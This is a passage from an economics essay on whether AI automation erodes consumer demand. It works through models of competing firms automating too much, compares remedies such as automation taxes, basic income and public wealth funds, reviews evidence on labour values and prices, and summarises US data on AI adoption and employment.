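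Workers need not be poor when the labour share is small, because wages can hold up while output grows, as in Restrepo's model. If the labour share fell from 60% to 5%, output would have to grow twelvefold for workers as a group to earn as much as before. If it fell to zero, they would earn nothing from their labour, however much output grew.

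## Whether competing firms automate too much, and what remedies the models favour

Most firms today sell to people who live on wages, so mass layoffs can reduce their sales. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University argue that competition prevents managers from stopping in time, even if they foresee the damage. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, while its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

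### Seven firms with the same customers

The model describes an industry of N identical firms. Each task costs w when a worker does it and c when AI does it, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's goods. A worker who loses a job recovers a share η of the lost pay from a new job or from benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. In the basic version, owners spend nothing in the industry and wages stay the same.

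One of the paper's examples has seven firms. AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's goods, and people who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay. If the wage is £1 a task, automating a task saves the firm 70p and costs the industry 0.5 × 0.7 × £1 = 35p in sales. The seven firms share that loss equally, so the firm that automates loses only 5p in sales. Switching a task to AI also has a cost, which rises steadily from zero for the easiest task to k = £1 for the hardest.

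After allowing for the 5p, a firm gains 65p from each task before the cost of handing it over, so it automates the 65% of tasks that cost less than that to hand over. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full 35p of lost sales and stop at 35%. In general:

- Competing firms automate a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of their tasks.
- Their joint profit is highest at (s − ℓ)/k.

To put this in money, suppose that each firm has 800 tasks, with one worker on each, and that customers from outside the industry spend £800 at each firm whatever happens:

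| Per firm | No automation | 35% automated | 65% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of its present and former workers | £800 | £604 | £436 |
| Sales | £1,200 | £1,102 | £1,018 |
| Costs | £800 | £653 | £605 |
| **Profit** | **£400** | **£449** | **£413** |

Knowing all this in advance doesn't help the firms. If all seven have stopped at 35% and one goes to 65%, its profit rises from £449 to £485 and each of the others loses £12. If the other six have already gone to 65% and one stays at 35%, it earns £377 instead of £413. Going to 65% earns a firm £36 more in both cases, so it doesn't need to guess what its rivals will do. An agreement to stop at 35% would break down for the same reason.

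A monopolist would stop automating at 35% because it would bear the whole loss of sales. Two firms would go to 52.5%, and a very large number would approach 70%. Competition usually benefits customers by pushing firms to cut costs, but here it also makes each firm care less about the spending its automation destroys.

The seven firms still earn more than they did before AI, £413 against £400, though less than the £449 they could have had. A small change would leave them poorer than when they started. If workers spent 60% of their income in the industry instead of 50%, each firm would end up about £20 worse off than if none had automated. If AI cost 40p a task instead of 30p, each would end up about £11 worse off. The loss is much larger if AI costs 60p a task, workers spend 80% of their income in the industry, and handing tasks over costs nothing. Each automated task then saves a firm 40p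 and destroys 56p of sales, of which that firm loses only 8p, so every firm automates everything and ends up £128 worse off than if none had.

Falling wages reduce excessive automation but don't eliminate it. If layoffs halved the wage to 50p, firms would automate 17.5% of tasks, although their joint profit would be highest at 2.5%.

### Whether the loss is in goods or only in money

In the basic model, a task yields one unit of output whether a worker or a machine does it. Each firm therefore makes 800 units in every column of the table, and it sells them all because the price falls until buyers take them. The price is £1.50 with no automation, £1.38 at 35% and £1.27 at 65%. When automation rises from 35% to 65%, the firm's revenue falls by £84, which is the amount its customers save on the same 800 units.

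Customers whose income doesn't depend on the industry gain most. They get 581 of each firm's 800 units when firms stop automating at 35%, and 629 when firms go on to 65%, while the workers' share drops from 219 to 171. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes the result of competition as a loss to the whole economy, but its measure counts only profits and workers' incomes, not what outside customers save.

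There can still be a real loss if the displaced workers produce too little elsewhere. Raising automation from 35% to 65% replaces 240 workers at each firm and takes £192, made up of £72 of AI and £120 of effort to hand the tasks over. If the 240 workers found equally productive jobs elsewhere, they would make £240 of other things and the economy would gain £48. If they could make only £72 of other things, the economy would lose £120. Both results assume that the £192 measures real resources, such as chips, electricity and engineers' time, and that the workers' free time is worth nothing.

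AI that makes more per task gives each firm a second reason to automate, since it can take a larger share of sales from its rivals. If an automated task yields two units instead of one, all seven firms in the example automate everything. The industry's output doubles, and the price drops to about 58p. Each firm's profit is £280, down from the £400 it earned before AI, because the gains in market share cancel out. Outside customers get 1,391 units per firm instead of 533, while workers get 209 instead of 267. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that their measure, which counts money, understates what people gain from the lower price, and they don't claim that better AI lowers welfare on balance.

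If the price were stuck at £1.50, a firm that automated 65% of its tasks could sell only about 680 of its 800 units. Firms would then cut production and leave part of their capacity idle, as they do in Imas's model of a collapse in demand.

Dropping the assumption that owners spend nothing in the industry changes the result only slightly, because each firm still shares its owner's spending with six rivals. If owners spend 20% of their profits there, firms automate 64% of tasks instead of 65%. If they spend half, firms automate 61%. The joint optimum stays at 35% in both cases.

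Owners' spending on other goods matters more. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, objects to Citrini that owners consume or invest the income that workers lose. The one-industry model doesn't track money after it goes to AI suppliers or owners spend it on other goods. Falk and Tsoukalas expect the problem to be worse with many industries, because people who lose their jobs buy less from all of them. But owners and AI suppliers also buy from all of them, so a model of one industry can't settle whether total spending falls.

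Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models a whole economy and finds that automation can leave people consuming less even when prices adjust until everything sells. In his unfavourable scenario, automation makes existing machinery obsolete, so the economy has to replace about 18% of its capital every year instead of 6%. It also makes it harder for low-skilled workers to become high-skilled, and much of the profit goes to owners outside the country's households. With higher productivity, less obsolescence and wider ownership, consumption rises instead. Bayraktar calls the unfavourable scenario a stress test and places the United States near the boundary between the two.

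Falk and Tsoukalas have also moderated their claims. Their March 2026 abstract said that "only" an automation tax could remove the problem. By August, the abstract quoted by John Ganz (2026) in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.* said that such a tax can. In a November 2026 revision, they argue that the mechanism can persist in a whole economy if people and firms are slow to adjust, and that transfers and worker shareholding need not remove it.

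### When keeping staff pays only if others do

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, automating is always the better choice for a firm. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, find that the better choice depends on what staff add to the product. They model firms in one region that already use AI, such as law practices and design studios. Each firm can keep a team of specialists to work with the AI, which costs a fixed payroll but improves the service. Or it can let AI do the team's work and pay a supplier outside the region a fee for each job.

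Suppose a team costs £100, and each firm has £210 of sales to clients outside the region. Local workers spend half their wages on local services, so sales are £260 if every firm keeps its team and £210 if none does. After paying for AI, a firm with a team keeps 90p of each pound of sales, and a firm without one keeps 50p. With these invented numbers, the profit of one firm is:

| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
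|---|---|---|
| It keeps its team | £134 | £89 |
| It automates | £130 | £105 |

Keeping its team is more profitable for a firm if the others keep theirs, because there is enough business to cover the payroll, but automating is more profitable if the others automate. Both outcomes can last, although every firm earns £29 more when they all keep their teams. Managers' expectations can then decide which outcome the region reaches, since a firm that expects sales to fall will cut its payroll, which helps to make them fall.

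This makes the remedy cheaper. Once more than 80% of the firms in the example have teams, keeping a team is profitable without help, so a government needs only to get them past that point. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms that keep their staff, much as carmakers in California and China must buy credits if they sell too few electric cars. If one firm in a hundred has a team, a charge of 16p on each of the other 99 gives it nearly £16, about the gap between £89 and £105. The payments need no public money and stop when the teams are back.

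Local ownership of the firms doesn't remove this trap and can widen the range of cases where it occurs. Fees to the AI supplier leave the region whoever owns the firms, but local owners would have spent part of that money in the region, so each fee costs the region more when the owners are local. Banerjee and Wang leave the supplier out of their measure of welfare, which makes sense for a city but not for the world, because the supplier's income is part of the world's.

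Their result also requires that a team with AI earns a better margin than AI alone. That advantage shrinks as AI working alone improves. The firms can then end up automating even though each would earn more if all kept their teams. If the advantage disappears, automating is simply more profitable, as it is for the seven firms.

### Taxing automation or paying people

*The AI Layoff Trap* compares six remedies by asking whether each one closes the gap between what competing firms do and what would maximise their joint profit. This table applies the paper's formulas to the seven firms:

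| Remedy | Competing firms automate | Joint profit is highest at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises recovered pay from 30% to 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Basic income of any size | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits at any rate | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% |
| Four of the seven firms agree to restrain themselves | 50% for the four, 65% for the rest | 35% |
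| Tax of 30p on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

The tax works because it charges a firm for the 30p of spending that its automation takes from the other six. The firm already loses 5p of sales itself, so with the tax it bears the full 35p and stops automating where a monopolist would.

A tax on profits does not change a firm's decision to automate. A firm that would have earned £413 by automating and £377 by holding back earns £248 or £226 after a 40% tax, so it still automates. Basic income does not change the decision either. The model assumes that people in work and people who have lost their jobs get the same payment, so the payment adds the same amount to sales whether or not a firm dismisses anyone.

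Retraining narrows the gap between the actual and best levels of automation, mainly by raising the best level, because workers who move to good jobs keep spending. If every displaced worker recovered all of their lost pay, firms would automate 70% of tasks, which would be the best level. If new jobs paid more than the old ones, firms would automate too little, and the remedy in the model would be a subsidy for automation.

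Profit-sharing barely reduces automation. Even if workers received all the profits, firms would still automate 61% of their tasks. No firm would share profits voluntarily, because workers would spend only 50p of each pound in the industry, and the firm would get back a seventh of that.

These results concern how much firms automate and have little bearing on whether people can buy things. At 65% automation, each firm's workers have lost £364 of income. A basic income that replaced it would bring £182 back to the industry and restore the firm's sales to £1,200. But if the firm's owner paid the £364, his income would fall from £413 to £231, because half of the money would go to other industries. An employer can't get richer by giving customers money to buy his products unless other employers do the same.

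Scott Santens, who campaigns for a universal basic income (UBI), argues in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that Falk and Tsoukalas's finding about basic income follows from how they define it. He says a secure income would let people retrain, hold out for a better job or start a business, which would raise the share of lost pay they recover. He also expects them to spend more on things that other people make. Falk and Tsoukalas say their result doesn't cover every kind of basic income, and they describe basic income as a complement to the tax.

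Santens cites research on Alaska, which has paid residents an annual dividend since 1982. Economists found no effect on overall employment and some increase in part-time work. This suggests that small payments don't make people stop working, but it is weak evidence that a basic income would help people who lose their jobs to AI earn their old pay again.

Falk and Tsoukalas want to slow automation, while Santens wants it to go as fast as it safely can. Santens would tax it to fund the basic income, not to discourage it. Those two aims conflict, because a tax that discourages automation raises less money.

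The tax also does not automatically leave everybody better off. With a 30p tax, each firm pays £84 on the 280 tasks it still automates. If the government returns that money to the firm, the firm earns £449. If it gives all the money to workers instead, their income is £688, compared with £436 without the tax, but the firm's profit is £407, slightly below the £413 it would earn without the tax. Returning a little over £12 to each firm would leave both workers and firms better off than they would be without the tax.

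To tax automated tasks, a tax authority would have to know how many tasks each firm has automated. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and AI purchase records, and they admit that firms might move abroad to avoid the tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers a tax on companies' use of AI instead. Taxing only the AI that firms buy from outside suppliers through software connections could encourage large firms to build their own. A tax on corporate income would also fall on profits unrelated to AI.

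Current taxes often encourage automation. An employer who replaces staff with AI stops paying payroll tax on them, which reduces funding for the pension and health programmes that displaced workers may need. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites research finding that existing tax codes favour capital over labour, so firms adopt machines that save payroll costs without making the economy more productive. Removing that advantage would be a smaller step than introducing a new tax on every automated task.

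### Shares that nobody can sell

Imas prefers wider ownership to taxes. If income is moving from wages to capital, he argues, everybody should own some capital through a public fund that invests in companies and pays dividends to citizens. His main example is Alaska's Permanent Fund. Under his proposal, people couldn't sell or trade their stakes. Otherwise some would sell because of an emergency, a mistake or a fraud, and be left with neither wages nor capital. Imas admits that this is paternalistic.

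He thinks such a fund could help with both dangers that economists have modelled. If owners spend too little, dividends give money to people who spend more. If young people save too little to replace the economy's machines, as in *Robots Are Us*, the fund holds capital on their behalf.

A fund that owns capital and pays its dividends to workers would have to be very large to restore output. In Imas's example, the labour share falls to 5% and output falls from 100 to 52. For output to return to 100, workers need to receive about 57% of all income. If they spend dividends as they spend wages, the fund has to own about 55% of the capital.

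A government can get those shares in several ways, and Imas's claim that a fund avoids the discouraging effect of taxes depends on which it chooses. Buying them would require taxing or borrowing. Santens would make public companies issue new shares equal to 1.5% of the total each year and give them to a national fund. If the fund sold nothing, it would own about 26% of those companies after 20 years and 55% after 53. Existing shareholders would lose part of their future profits, so the policy could discourage investment much as a tax on profits does. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* describes the economist Giacomo Corneo's argument that a public fund can capture the returns on capital without the economic losses that very high income taxes cause.

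A fund that owned half of each of the seven competing firms and only collected dividends would work like profit-sharing, and the firms would still automate 64% of their tasks. If the fund voted its shares, it could tell all seven to stop at 35%, because it would profit from their joint success. It would then be running a cartel, and customers would pay £1.38 instead of £1.27. If the fund paid its dividends to those same customers, the higher price would offset part of what they received.

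### Whether redistribution can pay for itself

Ganz sees the seven firms as an example of what Marx called coercive competition, in which each firm does what it must to survive and together they undermine the conditions they depend on. The firms closely resemble Marx's innovator, who triples his surplus value until his rivals copy him. But the seven firms lose profit because their customers have less money, whereas Marx's capitalists can sell every article at its value and still end up with a lower rate of profit. Giving customers money would help the seven firms, but it is much less clear that it would help Marx's capitalists.

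In the demand view, when firms pay no wages in the example of Kalecki's equation, sales and profits both equal the 40 that owners spend, although the machines could make 100. If the government taxes profits by 60 and gives the money to people who spend all of it, sales and profits both rise to 100, and owners keep 40 after tax. They can buy as much as before, and everybody else gets the 60 of output that previously went unmade. In the first year the government would have to borrow, since it can't take 60 out of profits of 40. The result also requires owners to go on spending 40. A tax that made them cancel their investments would reduce their profits and total sales.

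On a strict reading of Marx, the payments have to come out of surplus value, which only workers produce. Suppose automation cuts an employer's wage bill from 50 to 10 and the surplus value from 50 to 10, on a total capital of 150. The workers have lost 40 in wages, and taxing away all the remaining surplus value would replace only a quarter of that. Taxing half of it would cut the rate of profit from 6.7% to 3.3%. Payments can help firms sell their output and so turn existing surplus value into money, but they can't create more. Each further round of automation increases the number of people who need support and reduces the surplus value available to support them.

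This objection concerns profit more than whether there would be enough goods. Automation also reduces the labour time needed to make food and clothing. If the goods that displaced workers used to buy with their 40 now took a tenth of the labour to make, their value would be 4. The surplus value of 10 could cover this and leave capitalists with 6. Under full automation, the goods would have no value in Marx's sense and there would be no surplus value, so labour values couldn't show whether the payments were affordable.

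Steedman's equations can show the effect of a tax on profits because they are written in quantities of goods. In his economy without workers, a tax of half the owners' profits would let other people buy half of each year's surplus, which consists of a single consumption good. The tax would lower the rate of profit from 31.7% to 15.9% but leave the next year's surplus the same size.

The two theories differ in the same way over a public wealth fund. If Marx was right, the fund's dividends are a share of surplus value and would dwindle as the last jobs disappeared. In Steedman's economy, a fund that owned half of each of the three industries would receive half a unit of the consumption good every year, for as long as the machines kept replacing themselves.

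## Do prices and profits follow labour? The evidence

No economy has run without human labour, so nobody has seen whether profits would then vanish, as Marx's theory implies, or continue, as they do in Steedman's equations. Economists can test the theories only in economies where people still work, and there the theories often predict the same thing.

### What the evidence could show

If value means labour time, machines create none by definition, and no measurement could show otherwise. Profits don't easily separate the theories either. When the labour in Steedman's economy falls from one hour to a tenth of an hour, surplus value falls from 0.5 hours to 0.095. The owners' profit rises from half a consumption good to 0.95 of one, because each good now takes a tenth as much labour to make. A Marxist who says surplus value has fallen by about four-fifths and a Sraffian who says profit has nearly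 doubled are both right about the same accounts. Their answers become incompatible only when labour reaches zero.

Prices offer more to test, though not for every Marxist. *Deciphering the Drivers of Price-Labor Value Vector Proximity in Empirical Studies* (Moraitis and Basu, 2026) points out that followers of the "New Interpretation" use labour values to account for the economy's total income and for exploitation, and don't expect them to match the prices of particular goods. Many other Marxists do think prices fluctuate around labour values, and a poor match would count against their view.

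A close match between prices and labour content would only weakly support the labour theory of value, because rival theorists also expect one. Sraffians expect prices to stay close to labour content as long as every industry and its suppliers earn similar amounts of profit for each pound of wages. Marginalists expect competition to keep prices near costs, and wages make up much of any cost once we trace purchases back through the suppliers. A more informative test is therefore whether labour predicts prices better than other inputs do.

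### Calculating labour content

Researchers use input–output tables, in which government statisticians record how much each industry buys from every other. This invented economy has two industries:

| | Farms | Machine makers |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | £100 million | £50 million |
| Purchases from the other industry | £20 million | £10 million |
| Hours worked in the industry | 3.4 million | 1.1 million |
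| **Hours contained in its output** | **4.0 million** | **1.5 million** |
| Sales if prices followed labour | £109 million | £41 million |

Farms buy two-fifths of all machines, which adds two-fifths of the labour in machines, or 0.6 million hours, to the farms' own 3.4 million. Machine makers buy a tenth of farm output, which adds 0.4 million hours to their own 1.1 million. Each total depends on the other, so we have to solve the two equations together. The last row divides total sales of £150 million in proportion to the hours. Farm goods sell for 8% less than their labour content implies, and machines for 22% more. Weighted by sales, the average gap is 13%.

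The tables are in money because an industry such as "aircraft and parts" has no natural unit of output. *The Empirics of the Labour Theory of Value* (Cockshott, Cottrell and Valle Baeza, 2014) proves that using money does not distort the labour totals. If machine makers buy a tenth of all farm goods, they buy a tenth of the labour those goods contain, and doubling the price of farm goods would not change that share.

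Labour is harder to measure. Many studies use each industry's wage bill, which makes well-paid industries appear to use more labour than they do. For the United Kingdom, Cockshott and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between sales and labour content when they use wage bills, and an only slightly lower 0.96 when they convert wages into hours using each industry's average pay. The correlation is similarly strong in Sweden, where statisticians count labour in person-years. *A Geometric Approach to the Transformation Problem of Values* (2026) uses hours for 1,272 provincial industries in China, to avoid using wages, which are themselves prices, to explain prices.

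### How close the match is

Anwar Shaikh, an economist at the New School in New York, published the first systematic comparison in 1984. In Italy and the United States, industries' prices differed from what their labour content implied by roughly a fifth on average. Magariño Lafalla (2026), in *The Classical Theory of Relative Prices*, reviews the studies that followed and adds one of 63 Spanish industries. The table shows the average gap between market prices and two predictions, one from labour content and one from Marx's prices of production, which equalise the rate of profit:

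| | Gap from labour content | Gap from prices of production |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1947–72 | 12.2% | 13.6% |
| Spain, 2000 | 11.0% | 18.9% |
| Spain, 2010–16 | 18.6% | 20.2% |

The American study weights every industry equally, while the Spanish ones weight industries by size, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Işıkara and Mokre's *Price-Value Deviations and the Labor Theory of Value* extended the comparison to 42 countries between 2000 and 2017 and again found small gaps. According to a review in Counterfire, their later book puts the gap at 10 to 20% in almost all countries.

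These figures are impressive for a prediction that uses only labour, but they depend on the method. *Additive Labour Values and Prices of Production* uses German and Greek tables that let an industry make several products, and mostly finds considerably larger gaps. For Greece, the calculation did not produce economically meaningful labour values. In earlier work, Moraitis and Basu found that the gap varied a good deal between countries and that results changed with how researchers measured labour and machinery. They call the evidence more mixed than the literature suggests.

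### Whether industries only look alike because of their size

The economist Andrew Kliman objected in 2002 that the high correlations mostly reflect industry size. A large industry has high sales and employs many people, whatever the link between price and labour. Suppose four industries sell £1 billion, £10 billion, £100 billion and £1,000 billion of goods, and the first and third use twice as much labour per pound of sales as the others. The correlation between sales and labour is 0.99, although labour content is a poor guide to the relative prices of the first two industries' goods.

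Kliman corrected for industry size by dividing both sales and labour values by each industry's costs. The relationship between them then became weak and unstable in American data for 1977 to 1997. Cockshott and Cottrell replied that this amounts to "dividing through by the signal", because researchers calculate labour values from cost data.

In their later paper, Cockshott and colleagues also ask what "size" could mean apart from sales and employment. British farming covers the most land and the water industry delivers the most tonnes, yet neither has correspondingly large sales or employment. Two other critics, Jonathan Nitzan and Shimshon Bichler, wanted to compare price per unit with labour per unit instead. Cockshott and colleagues reply that such a correlation would be meaningless, because nobody can average the price of a barrel of oil with the price of a pencil.

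This answers Nitzan and Bichler, but the example of the four industries shows that a high correlation can still hide large differences in labour per pound. A better test is to calculate that ratio for each industry and see how much it varies, since dividing by sales removes size. For 100 British industries, Cockshott and Cottrell found that the standard deviation was about 20% of the average. They then did the same for other inputs, calculating the oil, electricity, or iron and steel that each industry's output needs:

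| Input | Correlation with sales | Standard deviation of input per pound, divided by the average |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.977 | 0.198 |
| Electricity | 0.826 | 3.69 |
| Oil | 0.799 | 11.41 |
| Iron and steel | 0.576 | 7.81 |

Oil correlates with prices much less closely than labour does, though it should do equally well if size alone produced the correlation. This is the strongest evidence for labour's special position. But the calculation leaves out the oil that workers use at home and on the way to work, which employers have to pay for through wages. The same omission matters in Steedman's economy, where a full count of software includes the software used to produce the worker's food.

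Soklis (2014), in *Commodities' Commodity Content and Prices*, included what workers consume and tried nearly 60 products of the French economy as the base. On his scale, 0% is a perfect match with prices and 100% the worst possible:

| Base | Prices of production, 1995 | Prices of production, 2005 | Market prices, 1995 | Market prices, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 11.3% | 11.5% | 65.6% | 31.7% |
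| Wholesale trade | 6.2% | 7.8% | 67.9% | 33.3% |
| Construction | 21.8% | 18.1% | 30.1% | 20.6% |
| Average of the products | 15.6% | 15.6% | 66.2% | 34.1% |

Labour came closer to prices than the average product did, though only slightly for market prices. Five products came closer than labour to prices of production in both years, and two came closer to market prices. The 65.6% gap for 1995 is also far larger than in other studies, as Soklis acknowledges.

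Oil probably does better in this kind of test because every industry employs people. If each hour of work carries the same amount of oil in the worker's food and heating, industries' total oil content becomes more alike. Soklis concludes that the data give economists no reason to rule out other bases in advance, not that wholesale trade is the source of value. A Sraffian would expect this result, because any basic commodity can serve as the measure in Sraffa's equations. Marxists are left with the argument that labour matters for some reason other than how well it predicts prices.

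### Nonsense data that also match

Shaikh showed in 1974 that a standard equation relating output to labour and capital would fit even invented data that spelled the word HUMBUG on a graph. In *Humbug Labor Values* (2026), his former student Sabatino makes a similar criticism of his own work on labour values. She objects that his method infers labour values from wages and sales, and then compares them with sales.

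To test the method, she first reproduced his American result for 1998. She then ran the same calculation on three sets of nonsense. In one, she shuffled sales, value added and pay among industries, so that workers in amusements and gambling earned an average of $1.4 million a year and federal employees $3,000. Another used random numbers. For the last, she wrote HUMBUG across the table of purchases in cells containing the number 11,111,111,111. The R² in this table is the share of the variation in sales that labour values account for:

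| Data | R² | Average error | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, 1998 | 0.96 | 14.4% | 0.23 |
| Shuffled | 0.95 | 14.8% | 0.26 |
| Random | 0.97 | 8.9% | 0.11 |
| HUMBUG | 0.99 | 1.8% | 0.09 |

Moraitis and Basu calculated the last column, which is zero when every industry has the same ratio of sales to labour content. They argue that the method is not circular, because calculating one number from another doesn't force the two to be close. They also looked into why Sabatino's random data matched so well. Sabatino had set wages at 1% of purchases in every random industry, so each spent the same 0.8% of its sales on wages. When Moraitis and Basu let this share vary between industries, the distance rose sharply.

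In the HUMBUG table, the inserted numbers are so large that industries use up nearly everything they produce among themselves. Each product's labour content is therefore an average over much the same suppliers. Writing the same letters with smaller numbers increased the distance between prices and labour values.

So the match between prices and labour isn't automatic, but it is weaker evidence about labour than Shaikh supposed. The match in the real economy was only slightly closer than in a hypothetical one where croupiers are millionaires. In *'Testing' the Labor Theory of Value with Metaphysical Alchemy*, Fix (2026) argues that Shaikh's method measures the share of each dollar spent in an industry that eventually reaches workers anywhere in the economy. The match is close because that share doesn't differ much between industries. Fix thinks the share is worth knowing, but as a fact about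 incomes.

Automation could make the share differ widely between goods. Suppose 60p of every pound spent on most goods ends up as wages, but only 6p of every pound spent on phones does, because machines make the phones, the parts and most of the equipment. Relative to their labour content, phones would then sell for ten times as much as other goods. A Marxist could attribute much of the difference to prices of production, since the phone industry would have a lot of capital and few workers. Sraffa's equations and marginal-cost pricing could also account for it. The close match in today's tables is therefore evidence about economies where most industries still depend on labour to a similar degree.

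### Whether capital-heavy industries earn less

In Marx's example of five industries, those with the most machinery would earn the lowest rate of profit if goods sold at their labour values, but all five would earn the same rate if goods sold at prices of production. Comparing both sets of prices with market prices therefore indirectly tests whether capital-heavy industries earn less.

The evidence is mixed on whether labour content or prices of production better predict market prices. Labour content came closer in the American and Spanish studies, but Counterfire reports that in Işıkara and Mokre's book, prices of production came closer in almost every country, by one or two percentage points. In the American study, the two predictions differed from each other by 16.9%, more than either differed from market prices.

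Price movements over time give some support to prices of production. Green Left's *Imperialism and environmental degradation under the light of Marx's value theory* describes the book's results for 1995 to 2020. Market prices moved around prices of production in 85 industries, moved towards them in another 35, and showed no strong connection to them in 11.

*Labour values, prices of production and the missing equalization of profit rates* (Fröhlich 2010) found that profit rates differed across German industries in 2000 and 2004. Persistent differences would be a problem for Sraffians as well as for Marx, because both assume that investors move their money until profit rates are equal. Marginalists can explain them more easily, since investors accept lower returns from safe industries and patents can keep returns high in others. Marx allowed for something similar when he left railways out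 of the average rate of profit.

### The rate of profit over time

In Soklis's French tables, the rate of profit fell from 32.2% in 1995 to 30.8% in 2005. The maximum rate, which owners would earn if workers received nothing, fell from 89.9% to 85.5%. This maximum corresponds to the 31.7% in Steedman's economy without workers. The actual rate was about 36% of the maximum in both years, so it fell because production used up a larger share of its own output, which rose from about 53% to 54%.

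Marx expected a change in this direction, but the French figures are weak evidence for his law. They cover one country at two dates, and their measure of capital includes only wages and the materials used up during production. It leaves out long-lasting factories and machines, which are central to Marx's argument.

Including machines in a company's capital changes its rate of profit considerably. Suppose a company earns £30 million a year on £100 million of wages and materials, a rate of 30%. If it also owns machines that cost £200 million, the rate is 10%. If falling prices mean it could now replace those machines for £100 million, the rate is 15%. Some economists value machines at what the company paid and others at what they would cost today, so they can disagree about whether the rate of profit has risen or fallen. The two methods differ most when equipment gets cheaper quickly, as computing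 equipment usually does.

Morris-Suzuki made an early attempt to observe the effect of robots on profit, using figures for Japan, where the company profit rate held steady while the number of robots grew. Japan had over 19,000 robots in 1982, when one estimate put the world total at more than 30,000, and a third of manufacturing companies in Tokyo, Nagoya and Osaka used them.

Marx's theory predicts a fall in total surplus value only if automation reduces the total amount of work. In Japan the workforce grew between the mid-1970s and 1982, and factory employees' average hours rose by about nine a month. Because labour had increased, a Marxist had no reason to expect profits to collapse. A Sraffian would expect cost-cutting robots to leave the rate of profit steady or raise it, as Okishio's theorem implies if real wages stay the same. A marginalist would expect the firms that adopted robots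 first to gain until their rivals caught up. The steady rate of profit is consistent with all three theories.

### Profits in the AI industry

Companies that design chips for AI have recently earned very large profits, while some of the leading developers of AI models still spend more than they earn. Neither fact shows whether machines create value. The chip designers employ engineers and buy from factories that employ workers, and a Marxist would add that they receive surplus value from other industries. Sraffians and marginalists would both expect the chip designers' profits to fall under certain conditions. A Sraffian would say the profits are above the general rate and should fall as competitors enter, while a marginalist would say they are the price of something scarce and should fall as it becomes more plentiful.

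The developers' losses don't show that AI output is worthless either. Developers pay for research and computing power before they have many customers, and competition limits what they can charge. Part of what they lose is also the chip designers' profit. Suppose a developer borrows money and pays £8 billion for chips, on which the designer makes a £4 billion profit. If the developer loses £5 billion that year, the two companies together have lost £1 billion. Kalecki's equation extends this to the whole economy, where a firm that borrows to buy equipment adds to its suppliers' profits.

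## Jobs, wages and spending since AI spread: the evidence

If automation leaves too few people able to buy what it produces, the damage should appear first in jobs and pay, and then in spending. The fullest data on all three come from the United States. By late 2026, they showed that AI use was spreading, young people in some occupations had fewer jobs, and workers' share of income had reached a record low, but output was still growing.

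### How much firms and workers use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the past fortnight. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*) to 25.0% by December 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

Part of the rise comes from changes in the survey question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes. It then asked about AI used in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, found that in October 2026 the Bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because of an executive order. The 25.0% figure probably includes answers to the new wording.

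Large firms are more likely to use AI. In the surveys up to early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees said they used it, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) estimates that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. Most of these firms used it in three business functions or fewer.

Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

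Surveys of employees also show that AI use is widespread but light. In a Gallup poll from the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily (Kemp 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). In a national survey from May, workers spent 6.3% of their hours using generative AI and saved 2.2% of their hours (Nordqvist 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*), or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week.

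If employers had cut staff to match all the time that workers report saving with AI, they would now use about 2% fewer hours of work. This is only a rough guide to how much labour AI could have replaced, because workers estimate their own savings and a survey of workers does not cover systems that run without them. No official statistic counts the tasks that firms have moved from people to AI.

### Fewer jobs for the young, little change in unemployment

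The strongest evidence of an effect on jobs comes from the records of ADP, America's largest payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap was 16% in the November 2025 version of the study, which Tawil (2026) cites in *The AI Labor Debate*.

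The 19% measures how far employment of young people in exposed occupations has fallen behind their employment in less exposed work, not how many were dismissed. Suppose 1,000 young people worked in an exposed occupation in 2022, and employment of young people in less exposed work has since grown by 10%. A 19% gap means that 891 work in the exposed occupation now, instead of the 1,100 who would if it had grown at the same rate. If the growth in less exposed work had been 25%, the same gap would leave about 1,012, slightly more than in 2022.

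Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, is sceptical that AI explains young graduates' trouble in the job market. In EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, which uses data up to the end of 2025, he notes that the job market for young graduates was unusually strong in the early 2020s and that unemployment later rose for other groups too. A general slowdown would explain the gap in the payroll data only if it hit AI-exposed occupations harder. That could have happened in software, where firms had hired heavily.

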